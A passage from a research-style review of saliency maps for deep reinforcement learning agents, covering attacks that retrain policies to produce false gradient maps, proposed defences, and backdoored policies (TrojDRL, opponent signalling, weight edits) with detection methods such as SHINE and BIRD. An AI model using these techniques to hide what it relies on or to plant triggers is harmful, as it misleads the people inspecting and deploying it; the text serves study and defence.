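Researchers had used Jacobian maps, the closest to the gradient maps that Huai and colleagues attacked, to support the most claims, and nobody had tested any of those claims. Some claims were also hard to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would prove that false.

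In one of the three exceptions, Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes. To test this, they placed an extra pellet beside a route from training, and the agent kept to the route without collecting it.

### Testing a claim by changing the game

Atrey and colleagues proposed that every claim based on a saliency map should name the objects that are bright, what they suggest the agent has learned to recognise, and the behaviour this leads to. The researcher then changes the game so that the objects move but keep their meaning, and computes the map again. If the claim is right, the brightness should follow the objects. The team did this with Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every brick and enemy. Moving an object inside the game produces a screen that the game could show, unlike blurring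 a patch of the screen.

They trained agents on two games with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and made Jacobian, perturbation and object maps of each.

In Breakout, strong agents often knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps tend to highlight the tunnel, and researchers had inferred that agents aim at it. When Atrey and colleagues slid the bricks sideways, the highlighting was dimmer when the tunnel was on the left and brighter when it was on the right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern around the tunnel still did not return. This counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general. The agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels where it usually digs them, and the test measured the highlighting, not where the agent sent the ball.

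The other game was Amidar, in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player's own figure. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent might have memorised which move goes with which score. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000, and averaged 50 samples of play for each change. The agent earned less, usually because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright as before. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table shows that three of the four are significant, though weak.

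Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence against the maps, because brightness did not show how much a change would hurt the agent. But the result also shows that the agent depended on the displayed score, since otherwise changing the score would not have affected its play. The map correctly marked which pixels mattered but could not show how the agent used them. A downloader would want to know that a policy relies on the score display, and a poisoned map could hide this.

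The remaining test concerned Amidar's enemies, which people thought grew brighter as they approached the player. This pattern was mostly absent. Over 1,000 frames of object maps, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.04.

The paper reports the same for the other two kinds of map, but its appendix supports this less clearly. In the perturbation maps, all five enemies did get brighter as they came closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. The effect was weak. It explained at most 10 per cent of the variation, and when the researchers moved the enemies, it was significant for only one enemy. For the Jacobian maps, the appendix gives the slope, correlation and p-value from the test with moved enemies as exactly zero.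 A slope of zero cannot have a p-value of zero, so the calculation probably failed.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, and that a hypothesis suggested by a map needs an experiment to support it. They tested only three hypotheses on two games, and they picked patterns that looked unusual, interesting or popular, so the results do not show how often interpretations of maps are wrong in general.

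Maps of clean agents can also look suspicious. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that the predictable opponent could not counter. This is one of the 43 claims that were not tested with a further experiment. The agent also had a memory, which a map of the current frame does not show. Whatever the explanation, a Pong map that fails to highlight the ball is not enough to show that someone has tampered with the policy.

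### Explaining the action or the reward

Even an accurate map of an action may not show why the action was worth taking. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most methods rely on "action matching", which looks for the pixels the network needs to produce the same action. In their view, this explains how the network calculates an action but not how the agent pursues reward. For example, steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid a collision and earn the same reward, so a map of the exact steering angle can include details that don't affect whether the car crashes.

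They also imagine two agents that see the same screen and both move right, one to catch a ball and the other to avoid one. They say action matching would explain both moves in the same way. This claim is too strong for gradient maps, because networks trained for different tasks would usually have different gradients even when they choose the same action.

Their alternative trains a mask that hides parts of the screen from the policy. The mask should leave the reward unchanged while showing as little as possible, so training maximises

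−E[(r − r′)²] − α Σⱼ mⱼ

where r is the reward with the full screen, r′ is the reward with the masked screen, mⱼ is the visibility of pixel j, from 0 to 1, and α sets the cost of showing more.

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches in Duckietown, a driving simulator. Action matching highlighted all three lines on the road, while the reward-based mask mostly kept only the white line on the right. When they removed the lines one at a time, the policy drove about as well without the yellow middle line, slightly worse without the left line and much worse without the right one. The reward-based mask had therefore kept the line that mattered most for reward.

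They also trained a policy on a road with no yellow line, and action matching still highlighted the middle line. The highlight may be relevant, although they treat this result as further proof that it is not. Training without a yellow line does not determine how the network responds to one, so the policy may well steer differently when a line appears. That matters to a downloader who wants to know which inputs can change the steering, even if the change does not reduce reward.

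On Atari, Yang and colleagues gave the policy only the pixels that each method highlighted and measured its average return over five random seeds.

| Game | Reward-based mask | Action-matching mask | Perturbation map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| SpaceInvaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

With gradient maps, the policy earned 29 to 40 per cent of what it earned with the reward-based mask. The comparison favours the two masks, because their training already involves running the policy on masked screens. Still, it suggests that MPDRLI corrupts one of the less informative kinds of map.

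Researchers have been slow to compare saliency methods with each other. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, knew of no earlier work that had computed and compared the faithfulness of different saliency maps for deep reinforcement learning. In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières counts 32 works on saliency maps, seven of which use gradients. Of the survey's 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, 55 (23 per cent) compare their method with another, and 55 include a user study. The field also has no common measure of a good explanation. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps of these agents as primarily exploratory.

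### Real faults that explanations have exposed

Saliency maps can be very useful for exploration. Greydanus and colleagues looked at perturbation maps of Ms. Pac-Man agents that played badly and noticed that the agents were tracking the corridors but not the ghosts. The maps did not prove anything by themselves, but they led the researchers to check the rewards and find that the agents were not penalized for being caught by a ghost.

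Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, found two faults in software that other people were using. CyberBattleSim is Microsoft's simulator of an attacker who moves from machine to machine through a company's network. AIRS does not produce a heatmap. It explains a whole episode by picking out the steps that mattered most to the final reward, using a separate model that learns to predict that reward from the sequence of states:

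r = Σᵢ θ(xᵢ) · g(xᵢ) + b

Here xᵢ is a summary of the episode up to step i, g turns it into a number, θ gives that number a weight, and b is a constant. The steps with the largest absolute weights are the most important. AIRS needs the states and the final reward, but not the policy's weights or Q-values.

In one failed episode, AIRS marked a middle step as the most important. Yu and colleagues replayed the episode, replaced the next action with a random one, and let the policy continue. This time it took over the whole network. In the original episode it had kept attacking machines it already controlled. They traced this to the reward function, which rewarded such attacks and did not penalise the time taken. Correcting both faults and retraining raised the success rate from 89.3 to 99.7 per cent on one network layout and from 80.5 to 92.5 per cent on another. Most of the gain came from adding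 the time penalty. Microsoft acknowledged the findings and labelled them enhancements.

Retraining against gradient saliency should barely affect AIRS. Yu and colleagues knew of only one attack on explanations of deep reinforcement learning, by Huai and colleagues, and they say it cannot be applied to their method. If a poisoned policy chooses the same actions as the original, it produces the same episodes, so AIRS learns from the same data. If it plays differently and earns the same score, the explanation may change, but it then describes what the new policy actually did.

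AIRS can't replace a saliency map, though, because it would mark the decisive moments of a Breakout game without showing whether the agent was relying on the ball or on hint pixels at the top of the screen. So while the success with CyberBattleSim is good evidence that explanations are useful, it only weakly supports the claim that a false gradient map does a downloader much harm.

In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) also explain decisions without gradients, and they cite the work of Atrey and colleagues as a reason to doubt saliency maps. They change one fact about a state at a time, such as the agent's position, and record when the action changes. In a small grid world, they found a state where the agent chose to move forward only there and in one neighbouring state. Almost any small change made the agent turn instead, a weakness that its reward did not reveal.

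### How much harm a false map does

The harm from a misleading map depends on how the map is used. Someone who uses it only to choose experiments may waste time on the wrong hypothesis or miss the right one, but the experimental results are still true. Someone who accepts a policy because its map looks sensible has no such results to check the map against.

The hint-pixel survey by Greydanus and colleagues suggests how far saliency maps can sway people. After watching the plain video, 68 per cent of the students said the hint-reading agent mainly used the ball to make decisions, but after seeing the maps, 68 per cent said it mainly used the hint pixels. A poisoned map that darkened the hints and highlighted the ball might have left most of them thinking the agent relied on the ball.

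Other studies suggest that people get less from explanations. When Iyer and colleagues tested people on object saliency maps of Ms. Pac-Man, accuracy was 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials and 65.5 per cent in the second. *ACTER* (2024) found that showing non-experts how other actions could have prevented an agent's failure did not help them diagnose or correct its failures. Removing explanations that help people little would do little harm, but false ones could still make people more confident. *When AI Persuades* (2026) sets out an experiment on that risk, which measures people's trust in wrong AI outputs that come with plausible explanations, but it does not involve heatmaps of game agents.

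A search of preprints from 2024 to late 2026 found no study that measured whether a poisoned policy's maps mislead people. Researchers could easily adapt the hint-pixel survey to measure this by retraining the hint-reading agent until its maps no longer show the hints, then asking new participants the same questions.

Programs can also use saliency maps without a person viewing them. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that differentiates a value function with respect to the screen, keeps the pixels with the largest gradients and masks out the rest. The method trains its own value function, so a poisoned download would not normally affect it. If someone adapted it to start from a downloaded DQN, false gradients could cause it to mask the ball out of the training images. Reversing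 only the gradients' signs would not have this effect, because the method ranks pixels by magnitude. The damage might be easier to notice than a person's mistaken belief, since an agent that learned from images without the ball would probably play badly.

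## Explanation methods and training changes meant to resist manipulation

Training does not constrain how a network responds to inputs that never occur, or what amount it adds equally to every action's score, and attacks on gradient maps exploit both. Researchers have tried to prevent these attacks by computing the map differently or by retraining the network. They have tested nearly all of these defenses on image classifiers rather than game agents.

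### Keeping only the directions in which real data vary

Anders and colleagues proposed removing the part of a gradient that points away from the data manifold. If h(x) is the original map and P is a matrix that keeps only the directions in which real inputs vary near x, the new map is

ĥ(x) = P h(x)

Two models that give the same output on every real input have identical projected gradients. In the loan example, tax is always 0.4 times income, so the direction to remove is (0, 0.4, −1). Removing it from the original weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) leaves (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Removing it from the inflated weights (0.9, 400.1, −1,000) leaves the same weights, which brings gender's share of the total back to 88 per cent.

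P has no known formula for images, so Anders and colleagues estimated it. For handwritten digits and clothing, they found each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface to them. This failed on CIFAR10 because a photograph's nearest neighbours were not slightly altered versions of it. For that dataset, they instead trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. Small changes to the code change the rebuilt image in realistic ways, and P keeps the strongest of these changes. The CIFAR10 estimate took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and Anders and colleagues describe estimating P for ImageNet as expensive and challenging.

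An attacker who expects the defender to use projection can retrain the model to manipulate the projected map instead. Anders and colleagues tried this with a penalty weight of 4, as in their main attack, and with a weight of 9. In both cases, the projected maps were considerably harder to push toward the target image, the number 42, than ordinary maps had been. The paper shows this improvement in plots but does not state its size.

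A downloader could collect plenty of Atari screens for the estimate by running the policy. However, Wakin and colleagues' results imply that a flat surface fits neighbouring screens poorly when sharp-edged objects move. The projection also protects only against changes that don't alter the scores on real inputs. For example, an attacker could add 10e to every score of a softmax policy, where e is the brightness of a border pixel. The projection removes the resulting false gradient if e is always 0.5, but keeps it if e changes during play, because the gradient then lies along the manifold.

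Sarpong and Commey similarly recommend querying a model only with realistic inputs when explaining it with LIME or SHAP. These methods alter a model's inputs and record how the output changes. An attacker can train a model to discriminate on real data but not on the unrealistic inputs that these methods create. Perturbation maps of game agents have the same weakness, because they blur one patch of the screen, which never happens in the game itself.

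### Averaging over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad computes the gradient at many noisy copies of the input and averages the results:

(1/N) Σᵢ ∂Q(s + nᵢ, a)/∂s

Each nᵢ is a fresh sample of random noise. Heo and colleagues retrained VGG19 to move its gradient map to the border of the image. Top-5 accuracy fell by about 10 points before the SmoothGrad map looked convincingly false, compared with a drop of about 1 point in their other attacks. They suggest that SmoothGrad is harder to manipulate because the attacker has to change the gradient at many points around each image.

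How much the averaging helps should depend on the shape of the false gradient. The ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret describe, ε sin(mx), can add a slope of 10 when ε is 0.01 and m is 1,000. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies that slope by exp(−m²σ²/2), which is exp(−50), or practically zero, when σ = 0.01. But the term 10(e − 0.5) has a slope of 10 everywhere, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

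Later evidence is less favourable to SmoothGrad. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, retrained classifiers so that their plain gradients highlighted the top-left corner. The retrained classifiers were as accurate as normally trained ones, but their SmoothGrad maps also became uninterpretable, although the retraining had not targeted them. The researchers had built images in which they knew which pixels indicated the class, and they scored each map by its intersection over union with those pixels. On a harder version of the MNIST digits, SmoothGrad scored 0.252 for the clean classifier and 0.158 for the manipulated one. On chest X-rays it fell from 0.045 to zero. These tasks have few classes and may be easier to attack than ImageNet, but they show that the large loss of accuracy on VGG19 is not a general rule.

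Small amounts of noise can reveal that someone has tampered with an image, so Heo and colleagues tested whether noise could also reveal a tampered network. They added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the weights of the original ResNet50 and of a copy retrained with the location penalty. The two networks lost accuracy in much the same way, so the noise did not expose the manipulation. It also failed to undo the manipulation, as the share of false maps did not change radically.

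### Explaining the gap between scores

Grad-CAM uses the derivatives of the chosen class's score. *DiffGradCAM* uses the derivatives of the gap between that score, y_c, and the others:

Δ_c = y_c − β(all other scores)

The function β can be the mean of the other scores, their maximum, or log-sum-exp, a smooth compromise between the two. Adding the same amount to every score leaves Δ_c unchanged. The paper also lists robustness to inflating a single score as an advantage, but this is a mistake because adding 2 to y_c alone raises Δ_c by 2.

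The method's developers tested it on four ImageNet classifiers. They retrained each one for one epoch (a single pass through the training images) to push its heatmap to the edges of the picture. They then compared the heatmaps for 5,000 validation images, five from each class, before and after retraining. The table gives the mean squared change between maps scaled from 0 to 1, so lower numbers mean greater resistance to manipulation. GradCAM++ is an older variant that also uses higher-order derivatives.

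| Map | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM, log-sum-exp | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++, mean | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

When it subtracted the mean, DiffGradCAM reduced the change by 55 to 84 per cent on three networks but gave no improvement on ConvNeXt. GradCAM++ did about as well without subtracting anything, and adding the mean subtraction to it made little difference. The benchmark is therefore only modest evidence that the subtraction itself provides the protection. The retraining also did not target the score gap directly, which an attacker who expected this method could do.

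The developers chose not to use pixel-removal tests. They argue that these tests measure how well an explanation holds up when pixels are altered, whereas the attack alters the network and preserves its predictions on natural images. A retrained network may respond strangely to an image with missing pixels, since such images are unnatural. But without a test of this kind, the benchmark measures only whether a map stays the same. A method that produced the same map for every network would get a perfect score. If retraining changed what a network relied on, a faithful map would change and score worse.

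The same idea applies to a DQN. To explain why the agent chose action a rather than action b, the downloader can compute

∂/∂s [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

The value of the state is the same for both actions, so the gap between their Q-values is also the gap between their advantages as Saulières defines them. Suppose that in Breakout the gradients of the Q-values at the ball, the paddle and the score display are (2.0, 1.5, 4.0) for "left" and (−1.0, 0.5, 4.0) for "right". A map of the Q-value for "left" ranks the score display first. The gradient of the gap is (3.0, 1.0, 0), so a map of the gap ranks the ball first and leaves out the score display.

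The display disappears from this map whether an attacker added its effect or the policy legitimately uses the score to predict future reward. The map is therefore suited to explaining the choice of action but not the prediction. The downloader also needs to choose b carefully, because the gap between two equivalent actions, such as some of those in Pong, would be mostly noise. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) also contrasts actions, using a method that aims to produce a separate saliency map for each.

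A gap map and a projection remove different false gradients, so a downloader could use both:

| Term that the attacker adds | Gap map | Projected map | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10e to every score, where e varies in play | Removes it | Keeps it | Remove it |
| 10(e − 0.5) to one score, where e is always 0.5 | Keeps it | Removes it | Remove it |

This assumes a perfect estimate of the manifold, and no one appears to have tested the combination.

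### Replacing batch-normalisation parameters

In *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024) designed a defence against networks whose explanations look normal until a trigger appears. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes several attacks that produce such networks, including the red herring, in which the trigger changes the prediction as well as the heatmap.

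The defence changes a network's batch-normalisation layers, which keep the values inside the network on a steady scale. For each channel, meaning the output of one convolutional filter, such a layer computes

z_out = γ · (z − μ̂)/√(σ̂² + ε) + β

The mean μ̂ and variance σ̂² are running averages from training, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned parameters. Kadir and colleagues compared 36 attacked networks with the originals. Retraining changed the other weights less in networks with these layers than in networks without them. The researchers concluded that γ and β absorb part of the attack.

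Their repair discards γ and β when the network is in use and recomputes the mean and variance from the current batch of images. If a channel's values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, they become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whatever parameters the attacker left in the layer. The repair requires no retraining.

The next table shows results against the red-herring attack on CIFAR10 images containing the trigger. The error is the mean squared difference from the clean network's map. Relevance-CAM is a heatmap method related to Grad-CAM and LRP.

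| Map that the attack targeted | Error, before → after | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.21 → 0.03 | 100% → 4% | 10% → 75% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.35 → 0.04 | 100% → 1% | 10% → 84% |
| Relevance-CAM | 0.30 → 0.02 | 100% → 1% | 10% → 85% |

Results for gradient maps were worse in other tests. When the attacker used structural similarity instead of squared error to shape the false map, the defence reduced the error on that measure only from 0.50 to 0.40, and raised the error on clean images from 0.22 to 0.40. On a dataset of traffic signs, the defence cut one network's accuracy on triggered images from 80 to 10 per cent. Kadir and colleagues blame the instability of gradient explanations, but this cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because an unstable heatmap does not change the classifier's predictions.

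The defence would probably do little to help the agents that Huai and colleagues poisoned. Their description of the DQN includes no batch-normalisation layers, and Kadir and colleagues found that attacks also succeeded on networks without such layers. The defence works best with batches of more than five images, but a game agent acts on one state at a time. The downloader could fill a batch with stored screens, but the agent's action could then depend on which screens were added. Kadir and colleagues also tested only attacks that use a trigger, which MPDRLI does not need.

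### Training for steadier maps

Some methods train the network to resist manipulation. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) adds training examples close to the real ones so that explanations stay stable around each real example. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs, makes saliency maps sparser and steadier under random noise but worsens another measure of stability.

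These methods address altered inputs, but someone who retrains the network later can still corrupt its maps. Heo and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet50, then continued the adversarial training with their location penalty added. The Grad-CAM map moved to the frame, and the network kept its accuracy on both ordinary and altered images.

The downloader can instead do the last round of training. In reinforcement learning, the closest method is the one that Xing and colleagues used to obtain cleaner gradient maps. The new policy is the "student", the old policy that it imitates is the "teacher", and the loss is

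L = E[(1/N) Σᵢ 1(Mᵢ ≤ 0.1) · Gᵢ] + α E[KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student)]

Mᵢ is the importance of input i in the teacher's perturbation map, and Gᵢ is its importance in the student's gradient map. Both run from 0 to 1. The function 1(·) is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to inputs where Mᵢ is 0.1 or less. KL measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's, and α sets the weight of this term.

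Xing and colleagues used 10,000 states from their grid world to measure how much importance each map gave to the agent and its target, and how much to empty squares. The original policy's gradient maps gave 56 units to the agent and target and 278 to the empty squares, while the student's gave 73 and zero. In a driving simulator, a gradient map took about 0.002 seconds to compute and a perturbation map 0.97 seconds, so only the gradient map was fast enough to use while the car was driving. The students also withstood four kinds of attack on their inputs better than the original policies did.

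This method might work well on a poisoned policy. The student starts from random weights, so it does not inherit the attacker's. It copies only action probabilities, which stay the same when the same amount is added to every score. The student also plays the game during training, which should help it avoid the collapse that Ostrovski and colleagues saw in networks that learned only from another agent's games.

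The penalty relies on the teacher's perturbation map. If the attacker has also corrupted that map, the penalty will train the student to hide the ball in its gradient map. Even if the perturbation map is accurate, the penalty can hide an input that matters a little, because it suppresses the gradient at every input below the threshold. Imitation without the penalty would avoid both problems, though the student's gradient map would probably be noisy.

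Xing and colleagues did not test their method on a poisoned policy, and searches up to late 2026 found no study that tested any of these repairs on one.

### Further training by the downloader

A downloader might hope that some extra training would wash out the manipulation. The loan model shows why it might not. Each step of plain gradient descent changes the weights w by a multiple of one applicant's inputs x:

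w ← w − η(p − y)x

Here η is the step size, p is the predicted probability and y is the correct answer. Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant, no step can move the weights along (0, 0.4, −1). The bank added 1,000 times that direction to the weights, and no amount of training on real applicants would remove it.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, would remove them slowly. With a step size of 0.01 and a decay rate of 0.0005, reducing the multiple from 1,000 to 10 would take about 920,000 steps. Training on slightly altered inputs should work much faster, because an error of 0.01 in the tax shifts the score by 10 and causes many wrong decisions.

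In a neural network, the same weights affect the response to real and unreal inputs, so ordinary training might gradually remove a false map unintentionally. The searches found no study that measured this in a poisoned policy. Further DQN training may have only a weak effect, because MPDRLI minimises the Bellman error while it corrupts the map. The poisoned network therefore starts with a low error, which leaves little for training to correct.

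The closest experimental evidence comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who retrained manipulated classifiers with a method called DiET. It looks for the smallest part of each image that preserves the network's output. It then trains a copy of the network to give the same output when a plain colour covers the rest of the image, and to match the original network's output on whole images. It repeats these steps with smaller and smaller parts. Unlike ordinary training, DiET uses unrealistic images and corrects the network's response to them.

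The parts DiET selected had an intersection over union of 0.454 on the manipulated digit classifier, almost the same as the 0.461 on the clean one. On the X-rays, the score was 0.631 for the manipulated network and 0.821 for the clean one. The retrained copies agreed with the manipulated networks on 97 to 100 per cent of the original images. The intersection over union scores are for DiET's own selections, so they don't show whether the plain gradient maps also recovered.

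DiET normally needs the full training set, but 1,500 unlabelled digit images worked nearly as well in a small test. With 95 per cent of each image covered, accuracy was 93.7 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent with the full set. Someone with a game policy could generate unlabelled screens by playing the game.

According to *Expose Before You Defend* (2024), backdoors partly resist further training because of neurons that stay inactive on clean data. This is roughly parallel to the way a false gradient can lie in directions along which clean data do not vary. In *BadPatches* (2025), removing inactive neurons and training for five more epochs cut the success rate of one backdoor in an image classifier to 3.8 per cent but left another at 31.4 per cent. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) reports that the same treatment worked against most backdoors in models that write code.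 The training step alone took 3 gigabytes of clean data, and the paper compares the difficulty of obtaining enough data to that of training the original model.

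## Backdoored policies in the reinforcement learning supply chain

Research on the dangers of downloaded policies has focused on backdoors rather than false explanations. A backdoored policy plays badly once its trigger appears, whereas a policy retrained with MPDRLI has no trigger and keeps playing well. If defences against backdoors also detected false heatmaps, people who download policies would already have several tools to choose from.

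### How attackers plant backdoors

The earliest demonstration of a backdoor in deep reinforcement learning agents is *TrojDRL* (2019), by Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues. The attacker either runs the training for a client or supplies the environment in which the client trains. The attacker stamps a small patch on some of the game screens used in training and falsifies the corresponding rewards. *TrojDRL* tests this on six Atari games. Altering only 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025 per cent, was enough to make the patch force one particular action.

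In Breakout, they picked a random moment, kept the patch on the screen from then on, and counted the states until the agent lost a life. The average was 24 for a backdoored agent and 723 for a normal one. Without the patch, the backdoored agent lasted 660 states and the normal one 613, so ordinary play gave no sign of the backdoor.

Later attacks require less access. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who downloads an opponent for an agent to practise against. The opponent makes only legal moves, but it occasionally signals by standing still for four steps. If the agent responds with certain bad moves, the opponent starts to lose on purpose. The agent learns to make those moves after the signal, and any later opponent who knows the signal can exploit this.

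Liu and colleagues tested the attack on Pong, Boxing and Surround, using two learning algorithms and networks with and without memory. When the signalling rate during training was 3 per cent, the trigger later worked between 31 and 91 per cent of the time. The paper's summary gives the best results, a success rate above 90 per cent and an 80 per cent fall in return. The return fell that far in three of the twelve combinations, all with memory, and only when the opponent used 30 per cent of its steps to signal. For a Pong agent without memory, the return fell by 39 per cent, from 15.3 to 9.4.

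The same Pong agent scored 15.3 against an opponent that never gave the signal, while an agent trained without the attack scored 18.9. A developer with a clean agent for comparison might notice the difference. Further training against normal opponents helped only a little, with 128,000 extra steps in Surround reducing the trigger's success rate from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent. One practical drawback of the attack is that the opponent needs program code to track its score and switch between behaviours, which a plain file of network weights cannot supply.

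Vyas and colleagues' two attacks target other points in the supply chain. One corrupts the rollout buffer, the software component that stores an agent's recent play for training. Every policy trained with the faulty component acquires the backdoor, so retraining from scratch with the same software does not remove it. The other attack edits a few weights of a finished policy, which takes minutes on a graphics processor and requires no training, validation or test data. Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks over 150 episodes on each of six Atari games. The table shows the percentage of a clean policy's score that the backdoored policy kept in ordinary play and the percentage of return it lost when the trigger appeared.

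| Game | Faulty component: score kept | Faulty component: return lost | Edited weights: score kept | Edited weights: return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Breakout | 97.8 | 40.8 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Qbert | 89.5 | 70.9 | 85.2 | 100.0 |
| Space Invaders | 98.0 | 77.9 | 100.0 | 73.4 |
| Seaquest | 75.8 | 98.7 | 87.3 | 97.6 |
| Beam Rider | 91.3 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 75.6 |

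When the trigger was present, the edited policies took the attacker's chosen action at least 99 per cent of the time in every game. With the faulty component, the figure was only 23 to 31 per cent in Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders. Both attacks had side effects. A policy that had lost a quarter of its score on Seaquest might well fail the validation games that Huai and colleagues expect a downloader to run.

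Vyas and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the weight edit can reduce clean performance. Their limit depends on the policy's weights, unlike the theorems of Huai and colleagues. But it assumes that the network has one hidden layer and that actions are continuous, whereas an Atari agent chooses among a few discrete actions.

An unmanipulated gradient map would probably not reveal the edited weights before the trigger appeared. The edit creates a chain of neurons that is almost always inactive on clean screens. An inactive ReLU neuron has a derivative of zero, so the chain adds nothing to the map. To detect the chain, the downloader would have to map a screen that already contained the trigger.

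*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the threat model of Huai and colleagues. In half of its main experiments, the attacker downloads a finished agent, retrains it to add a backdoor and republishes it; in the other half, the attacker interferes with the original training. The paper examines how backdoors interact with plasticity interventions, which are training techniques that help an agent keep learning, such as limiting the size of its weights. It covers 14,664 cases, 9,024 with single interventions and 5,640 with combinations. The tasks ranged from balancing a pole to controlling simulated robots, and did not include Atari games.

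Interventions mattered more when the attacker retrained a finished agent. Limiting the size of the weights reduced the backdoor's success rate by an average of 17 per cent, but it also reduced performance on the agent's proper task by 20 per cent. Only sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well after small changes, clearly made backdoors more effective on its own. On the robotic tasks, it raised the success rate from 17.8 to 32.6 per cent, and a combination of interventions raised it to 41.8 per cent. Even at that rate, retraining a finished robot controller was a fairly unreliable way to plant a backdoor.

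### How MPDRLI differs

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Trigger | When the return falls | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TrojDRL* | States and rewards during training, sometimes actions too | Patch on the screen | When the patch appears | Control of the training or its environment |
| Liu and colleagues | The opponent's moves during training | Four idle moves | When the signal appears, and somewhat at other times | A developer who trains against a downloaded opponent |
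| Vyas and colleagues, faulty component | The software that stores training experience | White pixels in a corner | When they appear, and at other times in some games | A developer who uses the component |
| Vyas and colleagues, edited weights | The finished policy's weights | Pattern of pixels | When the pattern appears, and at other times in some games | The finished policy |
| Ma and colleagues, retraining | The finished policy's weights | Change to the observed state | When the change appears | The finished policy and a copy of the task |
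| MPDRLI | The finished policy's weights | None | "Minor decrease" throughout | The finished policy, a copy of the game and a guess at the explanation method |

The last three attackers need similar access, and all could upload the resulting policy to a hub. After the upload, someone has to show a backdoored policy its trigger while it is running, but an attacker who uses MPDRLI has nothing more to do. However, a backdoor can do harm even if nobody looks at a heatmap.

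An attack without a trigger can still show in the agent's score. The attack in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also uses no trigger, but it falsifies the data from which an agent learns to predict its surroundings, to lower the agent's return. A downloader could discover a lower return by letting the agent play.

### How researchers find and remove backdoors

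Many defences try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change to the input that reliably makes the policy misbehave. They then train the policy to behave normally when that change is present. Kiourti and colleagues applied one such method, Neural Cleanse, to their Breakout agents. It produced a recognisable picture of the patch when the patch forced one particular action, but failed when the patch caused random actions, because the method assumes that a trigger leads to a single output.

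SHINE and BIRD are newer methods of this type, designed for reinforcement learning. Vyas and colleagues applied both defences to TrojDRL's backdoor and to weights they had edited themselves. The table gives the average game scores under each defence.

| Defence | Backdoor | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330.0 | 545.0 |
| SHINE | Edited weights | −20.4 | 5.0 | 190.0 |
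| BIRD | TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275.0 | 548.0 |
| BIRD | Edited weights | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |

Both defences repaired the older backdoor and largely failed on the newer one. Other papers disagree about how well SHINE works in general. *Plan2Cleanse* reports being unable to reproduce SHINE's published performance, even with the official code and advice from SHINE's first author. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports good results with SHINE, which on Breakout raised a backdoored agent's score from 33 to 571 with the trigger present.

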